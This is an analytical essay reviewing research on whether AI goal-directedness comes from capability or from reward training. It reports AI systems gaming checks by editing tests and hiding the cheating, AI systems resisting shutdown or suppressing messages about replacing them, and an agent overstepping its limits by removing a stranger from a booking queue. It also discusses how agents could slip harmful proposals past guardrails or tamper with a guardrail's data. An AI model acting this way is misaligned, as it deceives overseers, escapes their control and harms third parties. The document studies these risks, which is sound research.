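In outcome-based training, a model attempts each task many times and a checker scores the results. For a maths problem, the checker compares the final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs tests on the code. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal result is

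P(strategy after training) ∝ P(strategy before) × exp(average reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the formula for planning by inference, except that the selection for success now changes the model permanently and doesn't depend on what a user asks.

Suppose a model that repairs programs starts out attempting an honest repair 99 per cent of the time, and these repairs pass the tests 30 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent of the time it edits the tests, which always works. Training gives a reward of 1 for passing and penalises the model for departing from its starting behaviour. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the trained model edits the tests about 2 per cent of the time, and with a weak one (β = 0.1), about 92 per cent. If engineers edit the tests 1 per cent of the time, a model trained only to predict engineers should keep editing them 1 per cent of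 the time, however accurate it becomes.

Capability matters in this example too, but more of it can reduce the incentive to edit the tests. If the model could repair every program honestly, editing the tests would bring no extra reward, and the rate would stay at 1 per cent. With harder tasks, editing the tests would bring extra reward again.

A stronger behaviour isn't necessarily a goal. The model may have learned a habit of editing tests in certain kinds of project. Or it may have learned to aim at passing the tests, in which case it would look for another way to pass them if someone locked the test files. Both earn the same reward until the training tasks vary enough that the habit stops working. Some anecdotal evidence suggests more than a habit. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it sometimes hid its cheating by putting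 the code that returned the expected answers in different files.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that such cheating is now more than a collection of isolated bugs, because models can reason about how people evaluate them. Learning to cheat on tests could also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The insecure-code experiments make this plausible, although those models learned from examples instead of rewards. Their wider misbehaviour also depended on whether anyone had asked for insecure code, so the spread may depend not only on the cheating but also on whether the model learns that it is breaking the rules.

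### Bengio's explanation of recent misbehaviour

Bengio blames much of the recent misbehaviour on reinforcement learning, including "alignment training", which rewards a model for behaviour that human raters approve of or that another AI system predicts they would. Raters can be flattered or deceived, so this training may reward flattery and deception. He thinks it explains why models so often tell users what they want to hear.

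He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism and doesn't claim that the models are conscious. He thinks a larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, so he expects misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

Bengio's hypothesis and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* predict much the same trend for today's leading models. They make different predictions about a highly capable model that has had no outcome-based training, and none of the recent incidents involved such a model. Bengio's hypothesis also supports the kind of AI he is trying to build, which is a good reason to test it independently.

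### Preferences that become more consistent

The best-known evidence for the role of capability comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders because some models always answered "A" when they had no clear preference.

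They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. In their method, every outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes differ in value by 1 and each has a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 92 per cent of the time.

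This scale fitted the choices better in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model that chose at random would prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, or the reverse, in a quarter of triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed such a cycle.

Some of the results come closer to showing goals. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation was more likely than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models valued the situations more in line with the outcomes those situations tended to lead to, as we would expect if the models valued some things as means to an end. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

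However, Mazeika and colleagues did not hold training fixed. Most of their experiments used chat models, which are trained further after learning to predict text, and this further training differed between companies and model generations. Comparing models within one family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Without base models, we can't tell whether better text prediction alone would have produced the same consistency.

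Consistent preferences could belong to a character the model plays, because a model that is better at predicting a consistent person gives more consistent answers. Weaker models also misread more questions, which makes their preferences look less orderly than they may be. The increase in consistency is therefore good evidence that larger models report more stable preferences, but much weaker evidence that they act to bring about what they prefer.

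The models' preference for power didn't generally grow with scale either. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, while models moderately liked other kinds of power regardless of their size. Larger models were also less willing to have their own values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

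One of their experiments varied training while keeping model size fixed. Training Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73 to 91 per cent. This shows that training can change which outcomes a model says it prefers. But the model was trained on example answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

### Errors that become less consistent

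At first sight, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked whether models fail in a consistent direction, as we would expect from a system pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has a variance of 16 and no bias. Their mean squared errors are equal, but only the first model is wrong in the same direction every time. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is zero for the first model and one for the second.

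Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually running each task at least 30 times. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were also less consistent, though about as accurate on average, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. A lasting goal would matter most in long tasks, so this is some evidence against expecting current models to pursue hidden goals steadily through them.

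The effect of size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. These models share a basic design, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies. But the experiment included only models trained to reason at length before answering.

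Error-incoherence can also rise while a model gets better at pursuing a goal. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, while a large one has 1 of each. Error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but total error falls from 10 to 2, so the large model reaches the target more reliably. *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right, because preferences can become more consistent while the remaining mistakes become more random.

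Hägele and colleagues observed this pattern in networks trained only to predict. The networks learned from recordings of an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then continued from its own predictions. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. So a predictor can become better at reaching a target as it grows, without any rewards. But the target came from the optimiser in the recordings, just as a model that imitates a person with a goal gets the goal from that person.

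Hägele and colleagues also argue that AIs won't become optimisers without considerable effort, because optimisers are extremely rare among possible systems. This has the same weakness as LawZero's argument from rarity, since training routinely produces very rare systems. Hägele and colleagues' caveat about rewards is more important. They believe their tasks had clear and well-chosen targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, they expect the gap between the reward and what developers intended to account for a growing share of the remaining error as models improve. Bengio's account concerns this situation, so the main results from Hägele and colleagues don't count against it.

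### Measuring effort separately from ability

To tell a lack of ability from a lack of effort, Arghal and colleagues tested their model's basic skills before making its task harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built the distinction into their measure:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

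In one test of goal-directedness, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement was slightly wrong, so the model had to measure several times to be sure. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could average 17 cm by using its measuring skill fully but actually averages 16, it achieves half of the possible gain over chance, so its goal-directedness is one half. The researchers estimated measuring skill by testing the model on measuring alone.

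"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building. GPT-4o could assemble a given set of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

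This is good evidence that a model's goal-directedness does not always match its ability. The models also ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests that it depends partly on some lasting property of each model. That property could be its training, but Everitt and colleagues held neither ability nor training fixed across the eight models. They left out models that reason at length, which often made up the results of their own actions, so the study provides little evidence about the models trained most heavily with rewards. They also measured only how well models pursued a goal given in the prompt, so a model could score highly without having any goals of its own.

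### Whether stronger models misbehave more strategically

If capability makes models pursue instrumental goals, the misbehaviour of stronger models should depend more on whether it would help them. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models, 11 simulated workplaces and more than 600,000 runs. In one workplace, an AI decides which messages a chief executive should see and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

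The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, varied twelve features of each workplace independently. Six were strategic, including whether someone threatened to replace the AI, whether anyone would review its actions and whether misbehaving would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They measured how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, or a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent.

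Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well, and strategic features didn't become more or less influential in more capable models. More capable models did seem to respond more to a conflict between their goals and people's, though individual models varied a lot. The study grouped models by capability without separating the effects of training. But if capability and training both increased across the groups, as they usually do, the lack of a trend in the influence of strategic features is evidence against a strong effect of either, at least in these workplaces.

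The same study shows how easily an experiment can exaggerate such tendencies. The first versions of the workplaces usually produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers had to change them to get any. If they had changed only the scenarios with a threat, those scenarios could have produced more misbehaviour even if the threat itself had no effect. They reduced this risk by choosing the features and models at random while revising the scenarios.

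Power-seeking without encouragement also seems to be rare. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of frontier models, reports that an AI judge flagged it in 1.82 per cent of tasks. Human reviewers checked 51 of the flagged cases and rejected 11. The test readily detected power-seeking when the instructions explicitly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for it, so the rate probably isn't low because the test missed obvious cases. Such a rate could still matter a great deal for agents that carry out millions of tasks.

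### Varying the training

InstrumentalEval is a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 scenarios about avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. In one scenario, an AI manages a small team and must report a delay to a boss who may replace it. Another model judges whether the answer shows instrumental reasoning. The benchmark therefore tests models' written answers rather than their actions with tools.

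Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the benchmark on Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason at length. He added a short text to every prompt that either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or forbade behaviour such as deception and resistance to shutdown. The table gives the share of usable answers that the judge labelled instrumental.

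| Qwen3 model | Prompt encourages it | Prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 66% | 24% |
| 30B base | 60% | 25% |
| 4B instruction-following | 72% | 4% |
| 30B instruction-following | 82% | 3% |
| 4B reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30B reasoning | 73% | 4% |

Training made much more difference than size. It raised the rate of instrumental behaviour when the prompt encouraged it and lowered the rate when the prompt forbade it, so training probably mainly made the models follow the prompt. Hoscilowicz didn't test a neutral prompt, so the results don't show what any of the models would have done without encouragement or prohibition. The reasoning models didn't consistently show more instrumental behaviour than the instruction-trained ones.

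*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of outcome-based training. It used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to predict text, then imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems with checkable solutions. The study gave 16 of the copies the same 76 scenarios.

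| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38% |
| Outcome-based training, step 50 | 38% |
| Step 200 | 46% |
| Step 600 | 32% |
| Step 1,375 | 17% |
| Final model | 12% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise during outcome-based training followed by a long decline. The decline is convincing as a description of the scores, but the rise is less convincing. Most of the rise came before outcome-based training began, and the rates at the steps on either side of the peak at step 200 were 34 and 38 per cent. With only 76 scenarios, the peak could easily be chance. The difference between the first and final copies is harder to explain by chance, because thirteen scenarios changed from instrumental to non-instrumental and only three changed in the other direction.

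On this benchmark, long outcome-based training was associated with less instrumental reasoning. The researchers suggest that rewarding a model for passing maths or code checks gives it little direct reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown. If so, the effect depends on which tasks developers reward, and training an agent to finish long real-world jobs might have a very different effect from training it to solve equations.

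There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The two AI judges agreed on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If outcome-based training made the model reason for longer, the limit may have cut off more of its later answers before they reached a plan, which could lower the rate even if the model's tendencies stayed the same. The copies were probably not equally capable, so ability may have changed along with training.

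The researchers also tested a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters. Its rate of instrumental answers fell from 36 per cent after imitation to 22 per cent in the final version. At both stages, its rate was about ten percentage points higher than the smaller model's. Chance could explain the difference between the final versions, which differed on only 18 scenarios. The larger model alone gave an instrumental answer in 13 of them, and the smaller one alone in 5. In the Qwen3 results, size had no consistent effect. Together, the two studies suggest that training affects these answers more than size does, but that more training doesn't consistently make them more or less instrumental.

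### An experiment to separate the two

To separate capability from outcome-based training, researchers need models that are equally capable but differ in whether rewards shaped them. They could start with two copies of the same base model. One would learn only to predict more text, including records of people solving problems. The other would practise the same kinds of problem and receive rewards for success. They would save versions of both throughout training and compare the goal-directedness of those with equal scores on separate tests of ability. Repeating this with a smaller and a larger base model would show the effect of capability with the kind of training held fixed.

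Each pair would then work in the same scaffold, with the same tools and instructions. Some tasks could include a shutdown message, a test that nobody can pass honestly, or a useless key like the one in Arghal and colleagues' grids. As in *Propensity Inference*, the researchers would vary whether resisting or cheating helped. If both kinds of model responded more to this difference as they became more capable, that would support the view that capability brings goals. If only the rewarded models did, Bengio's explanation would be much more plausible.

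A third copy could help to show whether reward hacking leads to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. It would practise the same problems as the other rewarded copy, but with a checker it could fool instead of one it couldn't. If it then misbehaved more on unrelated tasks than the other copy did, the rewards for cheating would be the likely cause.

Because the behaviour is rare, researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 4 per cent. On a benchmark of 76 scenarios, a rate of 2 per cent would mean one or two cases.

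Matching the two models in ability would probably be the hardest part. The records of problem-solving would have to come from people, because records from a rewarded AI could pass on its goals through imitation. People may not have written enough of them. Two models with equal scores on short problems may also differ on long ones, where persistence matters most. And if no amount of training on prediction made the unrewarded copy as capable as the rewarded one, the researchers couldn't compare them at the most important levels of ability. They would learn only that, with these methods, training without rewards produces a less capable model.

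## Whether a part without goals makes the whole system safe

Even if developers built a highly capable predictor and tests found no goals in it, its effects would depend on what people connected it to. People could use it to answer questions, or to screen the actions that a separate AI agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. They could also make it the core of an agent, with a scaffold that uses it to predict the outcome of each possible action and then carries out the most promising one. If the predictor were the same in all three cases, any difference in safety would come from the rest of the system.

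### What the guarantee covers

The Scientist AI guarantee mainly covers what happens when a predictor gives answers with its harm check in place. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

Screening is harder to classify. In the mental-health example from the safety case, the predictor checks the replies of a separate chatbot, so its designers clearly want the argument to cover screening. But the argument depends on the assumption that serious harm requires many errors that fit together, which a predictor without goals would be unlikely to make. An agent that writes the proposals can supply that coordination itself by trying many plans and keeping the ones that pass. A few scattered, unintentional errors in the predictor might then be enough to allow serious harm. Many more predictors would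 count as dangerous in that setting, and R_shell, the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss, might no longer be small.

### How the guardrail works

A guardrail withholds an output or action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. In the Scientist AI design, people first describe a harmful event in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets two estimates from the predictor: the probability of the event if it releases the answer (*p*₁), and the probability if it withholds that answer and treats all other questions as usual (*p*₀). It then compares the odds, and releases the answer only if

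[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] < limit

Suppose the harm has a one-in-a-million chance if the scaffold withholds the answer, and the limit is ten. The scaffold can then release answers that raise the chance to just under one in 100,000. If the harm already had a 10 per cent chance, the same limit would allow answers that raise it to almost 53 per cent. The rule therefore allows a much larger increase in risk for harms that are already likely than for very unlikely ones, unless the designers choose a lower limit for the likely harms.

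Withholding an answer usually leaves things as they were, but blocking an agent's action may not. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, has to do something. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a cautious default for such cases, such as slowing down and pulling over. Somebody has to design that default, and the default itself may be dangerous.

### Risks that add up

The limit applies to each answer separately. Once the scaffold releases an answer, any risk from that answer becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. Six answers that each multiply the odds of a harm by just under ten can therefore raise its probability from one in a million to nearly one in two, even though each answer passes the check.

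The safety case sets a second limit for the whole deployment to account for this problem. The scaffold could divide this limit among the answers. If the system will give 1,000 answers and may raise the odds tenfold in total, each answer can raise them by only about 0.23 per cent. Few predictors could estimate the risk of an answer that precisely. Developers would also need to show how the individual risks combine, because the theorem doesn't show this.

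Dividing the budget doesn't help with harmful proposals that the guardrail fails to recognise. Suppose it misses one in 1,000 and its misses are independent. If an agent makes 1,000 harmful proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

An agent can get a harmful proposal past a guardrail without wanting to cause harm. If a scaffold requests repairs until the tests pass, adding a guardrail would make it request repairs until one passes both the tests and the guardrail. If the agent can learn from refusals, its later proposals may be more likely to get through than its first. But if all 1,000 proposals are small variations on one plan, the guardrail may block them all, and the chance that it misses any could be much closer to one in 1,000.

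Designers can reduce the risk, but each method has a drawback. They can set the limit lower to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates. But if the highest acceptable risk is one in 100,000 and the estimates can be wrong by one in 50,000, no answer can pass. Designers can also withhold answers whenever the predictor is very uncertain, although it will often be most uncertain about the new problems that people most want help with. Stopping an agent after ten refusals reduces the 63 per cent chance to about 1 per cent. But if the guardrail wrongly refuses one harmless proposal in 100, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach ten refusals after about 1,000 proposals on average.

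### Bounds on an agent's actions

A guardrail can also make mistakes because the true theory of the world is uncertain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member expects an action to cause harm and the others don't, a majority vote will approve the action. It is safer to follow the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

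Their guardrail ranks the theories by probability, given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | action, theory) among the theories kept

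The proof uses the fact that data are unlikely to discredit the theory that produced them. The chance that the true theory's probability *ever* falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. While its probability stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the most pessimistic theory it keeps must predict at least as much harm as the true one. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, α must be below one in 20,000, so the guardrail would have to keep some very unlikely theories.

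One theorem shows that if the observations are independent and come from a source that never changes, the guardrail eventually needs only one theory, the one with the largest product of its probability and its predicted harm. The theorem gives no estimate of how much data this takes, and an agent that learns as it acts will usually break the assumption. Another result doesn't need the assumption but gives a weaker bound, because the guardrail must divide the product by δ times the true theory's initial probability. In the example above, that means multiplying by 20,000, so the bound on the probability of harm could easily exceed one.

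The main bound is the best argument that a goalless part could make a larger system safe, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goals or on how the agent chose its action. The failure probability δ also covers every action at every time, so it doesn't grow with the number of proposals. But the bound holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers and the probabilities are exact. It also limits the risk of each action separately. If every action has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm over 25 actions is about 93 per cent.

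Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent preferred levers it expected to pay well, but a payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. There were only 1,024 possible descriptions of how the levers paid, few enough to calculate exact probabilities.

In this small test, run over 10,000 games, a very small α gave the strongest guarantee, but the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and the agent earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the predictions of all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the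 limit was 10 per cent per action.

A real guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. If the agent can do this, the guardrail's accuracy depends on the agent's goals, and the bound loses its most attractive feature.

The agent might also tamper with the data that the guardrail learns from. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. After that, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. The proposed solution is to count tampering as a harm, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt while it still gives weight to both theories.

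### A predictor inside an agent

Lu and Bengio (2026) describe in *AI Safety* how an agent could use Scientist AI. A scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their consequences. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness. Other code compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

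This arrangement has an advantage over training a network to pursue goals, because people can read the goal in the scaffold, whereas a goal in a network's weights may be very hard to find. But the system as a whole is still an agent, and even a readable goal may lead to a plan that nobody intended.

Lu and Bengio cite an ABC News report about an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't.

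The agent ran on Claude, which is not a pure predictor. But an agent built around an honest predictor could also remove someone ahead of the man, because the predictor would correctly predict that this would move him up. A guardrail would prevent this only if it covered minor harms to strangers, which a guardrail against catastrophes would not. The booking software could have prevented it, whatever model the agent used, by checking who owned the reservation. This supports Lu and Bengio's view that a predictor also needs controls on the software around it, including limits on what an agent has permission to do.

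The surrounding system could also acquire goals. If the predictor needs to search the web or run a simulation, something has to choose which search or simulation to run. Bengio and colleagues would allow a trained component to do this if its training defined success as better predictions and not as effects on the world. But this component would learn from the results of its choices, and the predictor's safety bound doesn't show that such a component has no hidden goals. Its developers would need a separate argument for that.

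### Honest answers and harmful users

A predictor without goals can still help people with harmful goals. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues list possible misuses, including designing biological weapons, improving explosives and writing propaganda to influence elections. Making the predictor honest would not prevent these misuses, since accurate answers would make it more useful for all of them.

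The guardrail could take into account what a user is likely to do with an answer. Fornasiere and colleagues are also optimistic that their two restrictions on public users may be enough to make a public service safe. Users could ask only about facts, and not about how agents would behave. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

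However, people can make plans from facts. A burglar who can't ask how an expert would rob a museum could still ask which doors have alarms, when the guards change shifts and how long the police take to arrive. The guardrail would have to detect the plan from the combination of questions, which would be difficult if the burglar used several accounts.

The restrictions would also rule out many good questions. For example, a health ministry couldn't ask how many people would accept a new vaccine. The restrictions would limit who can use the predictor's knowledge of human behaviour, but the predictor would still need that knowledge, because the guardrail can't estimate the risk of an answer without predicting what people will do with it.

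Anyone with a full copy of the system could remove both the guardrail and the restrictions, because they are separate from the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore say that access will need to be restricted and regulated. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions alone can't deal with misuse, and call for laws and international treaties.

### Several predictors at once

The safety case covers only predictors used one at a time, and predictors that are safe individually may still cause harm together. Suppose ten full hospitals each use a predictor to find somewhere to send five patients. Each predictor correctly reports that the same nearby hospital has 12 free beds, and the ten hospitals send it 50 patients. None of the predictors has a goal, and any one of their reports would have been harmless on its own. To foresee the problem, each predictor would have to forecast what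 the others would report, and those reports might depend on its own.

Using copies of the same predictor creates a different problem, because the copies share the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 companies each build their own guardrail, and each guardrail independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of missing a certain kind of attack. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one company is vulnerable, but almost no chance that many are. If all the companies use copies of one guardrail, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none is vulnerable and a 0.1 per cent chance that they all are. The expected number of vulnerable companies is one in both cases. A second copy of a predictor is also a poor check on the first, because the false belief that makes the first copy's answer wrong can make the second copy rate that answer as safe.

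## Whether systems without goals can do the hard work and compete

A safe predictor protects people only if they use it instead of something more dangerous. They might not if the necessity claim is true, meaning that only a system that pursues goals can do the hardest work. Even if a predictor could do that work, companies might still choose agents because agents are quicker and more profitable. Laws and money can change what companies choose, but they can't give a predictor an ability it lacks.

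### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tool AIs both at hard work and in economic competition. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If an AI takes an hour to draft a contract and a lawyer takes five minutes to check it, removing the lawyer saves about 8 per cent of the time. If a better AI drafts the contract in one minute, removing the lawyer makes the process six times as fast. The gain from removing people therefore grows as AI improves, and a company might accept somewhat worse work to get it.

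People may also stop being useful for checking an AI system's work. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

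Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the result shows who was right and a bad move hurts nobody else. A hospital has more reason to keep a doctor in the process, even if the doctor slows it down. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain.

His economic argument is about keeping a person in the process, so it doesn't count against predictors themselves. A scaffold can query a predictor about consequences and then act without waiting for a person. A company could get much of the speed from such an agent, and people could read its goal in its code. The company would then need to know whether the agent works as well as one trained on outcomes.

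### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at prediction itself, because they can choose what to compute and what to observe. A network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to work on a hard question. Its developers can also let it pick its training examples, ask for new ones or run experiments.

Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether it has melted at one temperature. Picking temperatures at random takes about 2,000 tests on average to narrow the range to one degree, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten. A system that chooses what to try can also learn about situations that nobody has recorded. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it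 about as good as a professional. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose not to act and do what a tool would have done, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. But this compares the best possible systems, and Gwern notes that a real agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't show that the advantage is large.

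Many of Gwern's examples don't require a goal about the outside world. For example, ordinary training for accuracy can teach a network to choose which part of an image to examine, and that choice affects only the network's calculation. Gwern is right that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings, since drivers who follow a route planner change the traffic. But the planner can affect traffic without choosing routes for that purpose. Cases that require data nobody has collected are harder for a predictor without goals.

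### How far prediction alone can go

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting static data, though he doesn't deny that agents are useful. He compares the pretrained model behind GPT-3.5 to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, with a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot. He estimates that prediction took 99.9 per cent of the computation. A model that learns from static text never has to wait for a result. If each update instead required the model to act and wait for a reward, 3.6 trillion updates would take about 114,000 years at one second per action.

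However, many copies of a model can act at the same time, so a million copies in a simulation would need only about six weeks. If each action were a laboratory experiment lasting a day, they would need nearly 10,000 years, so Barak's argument is strongest where progress depends on slow actions in the real world. His 99.9 per cent figure also applies to an older generation of models, and developers have since made more use of reinforcement learning. The light adapter might also supply something essential to the system's ability, even if it accounts for little of the computation.

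Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, largely agrees with Barak about where today's abilities come from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a post about artificial superintelligence, he attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to imitation. He cites three papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

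This could be true if rewards mostly make rare successes common. If a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 200 attempts is right. Outcome-based training might make it succeed on the first attempt, which is far more useful but isn't a new ability. Ordinary software can find a correct mathematical proof among the 200 attempts, but no software can reliably find a good business plan, so the base model's ability to write one would be much harder to use.

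### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues from what long tasks require. He counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

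Long engineering projects involve many surprises, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would never finish. Soares therefore thinks that skill at long tasks is more or less the same thing as this kind of persistent wanting. He also claims, though he says he argues for it less, that a system may want something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they invented birth control. A system that persistently wanted something else would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

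Soares is right that the link between long tasks and wanting is almost tautological, but it applies to whatever carries out the whole task. A loop that keeps requesting repairs until a program passes its tests wants the tests to pass, in Soares's sense, even if the predictor inside it has no such goal. Soares's argument therefore supports the necessity claim for the larger system but not for the predictor. Somebody also typed in the loop's target, so there is less reason to expect the system to want something else.

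*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and stronger models may simply be better at most tests. A system can also use adaptability to pursue any goal, so the correlations don't show that the models had goals of their own.

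Coding agents offer a less formal test. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), the podcast host Liron Shapira said he used to think a capable AI would take extreme measures even for a small task, but he found that the coding agent Claude Code worked for a while and then stopped to wait for the next command. That is one user's impression. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they couldn't pass a test honestly. Skill at tasks lasting hours seems compatible with both stopping for instructions and taking extreme measures.

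### Discovery and the sealed box

Byrnes has a stronger argument that goals are necessary. An AI that does something impressive must have some way of finding the right actions, and he sees only two that work in practice. It can imitate people who already do such things, or search for actions that lead to results it wants. He thinks imitation keeps some human restraint but can't go far beyond human knowledge.

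Byrnes's test is to seal millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world, leave them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and see whether they have developed new science and technology. Humanity passed a similar test, developing science and technology without textbooks from outside. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he writes that this kind of progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them.

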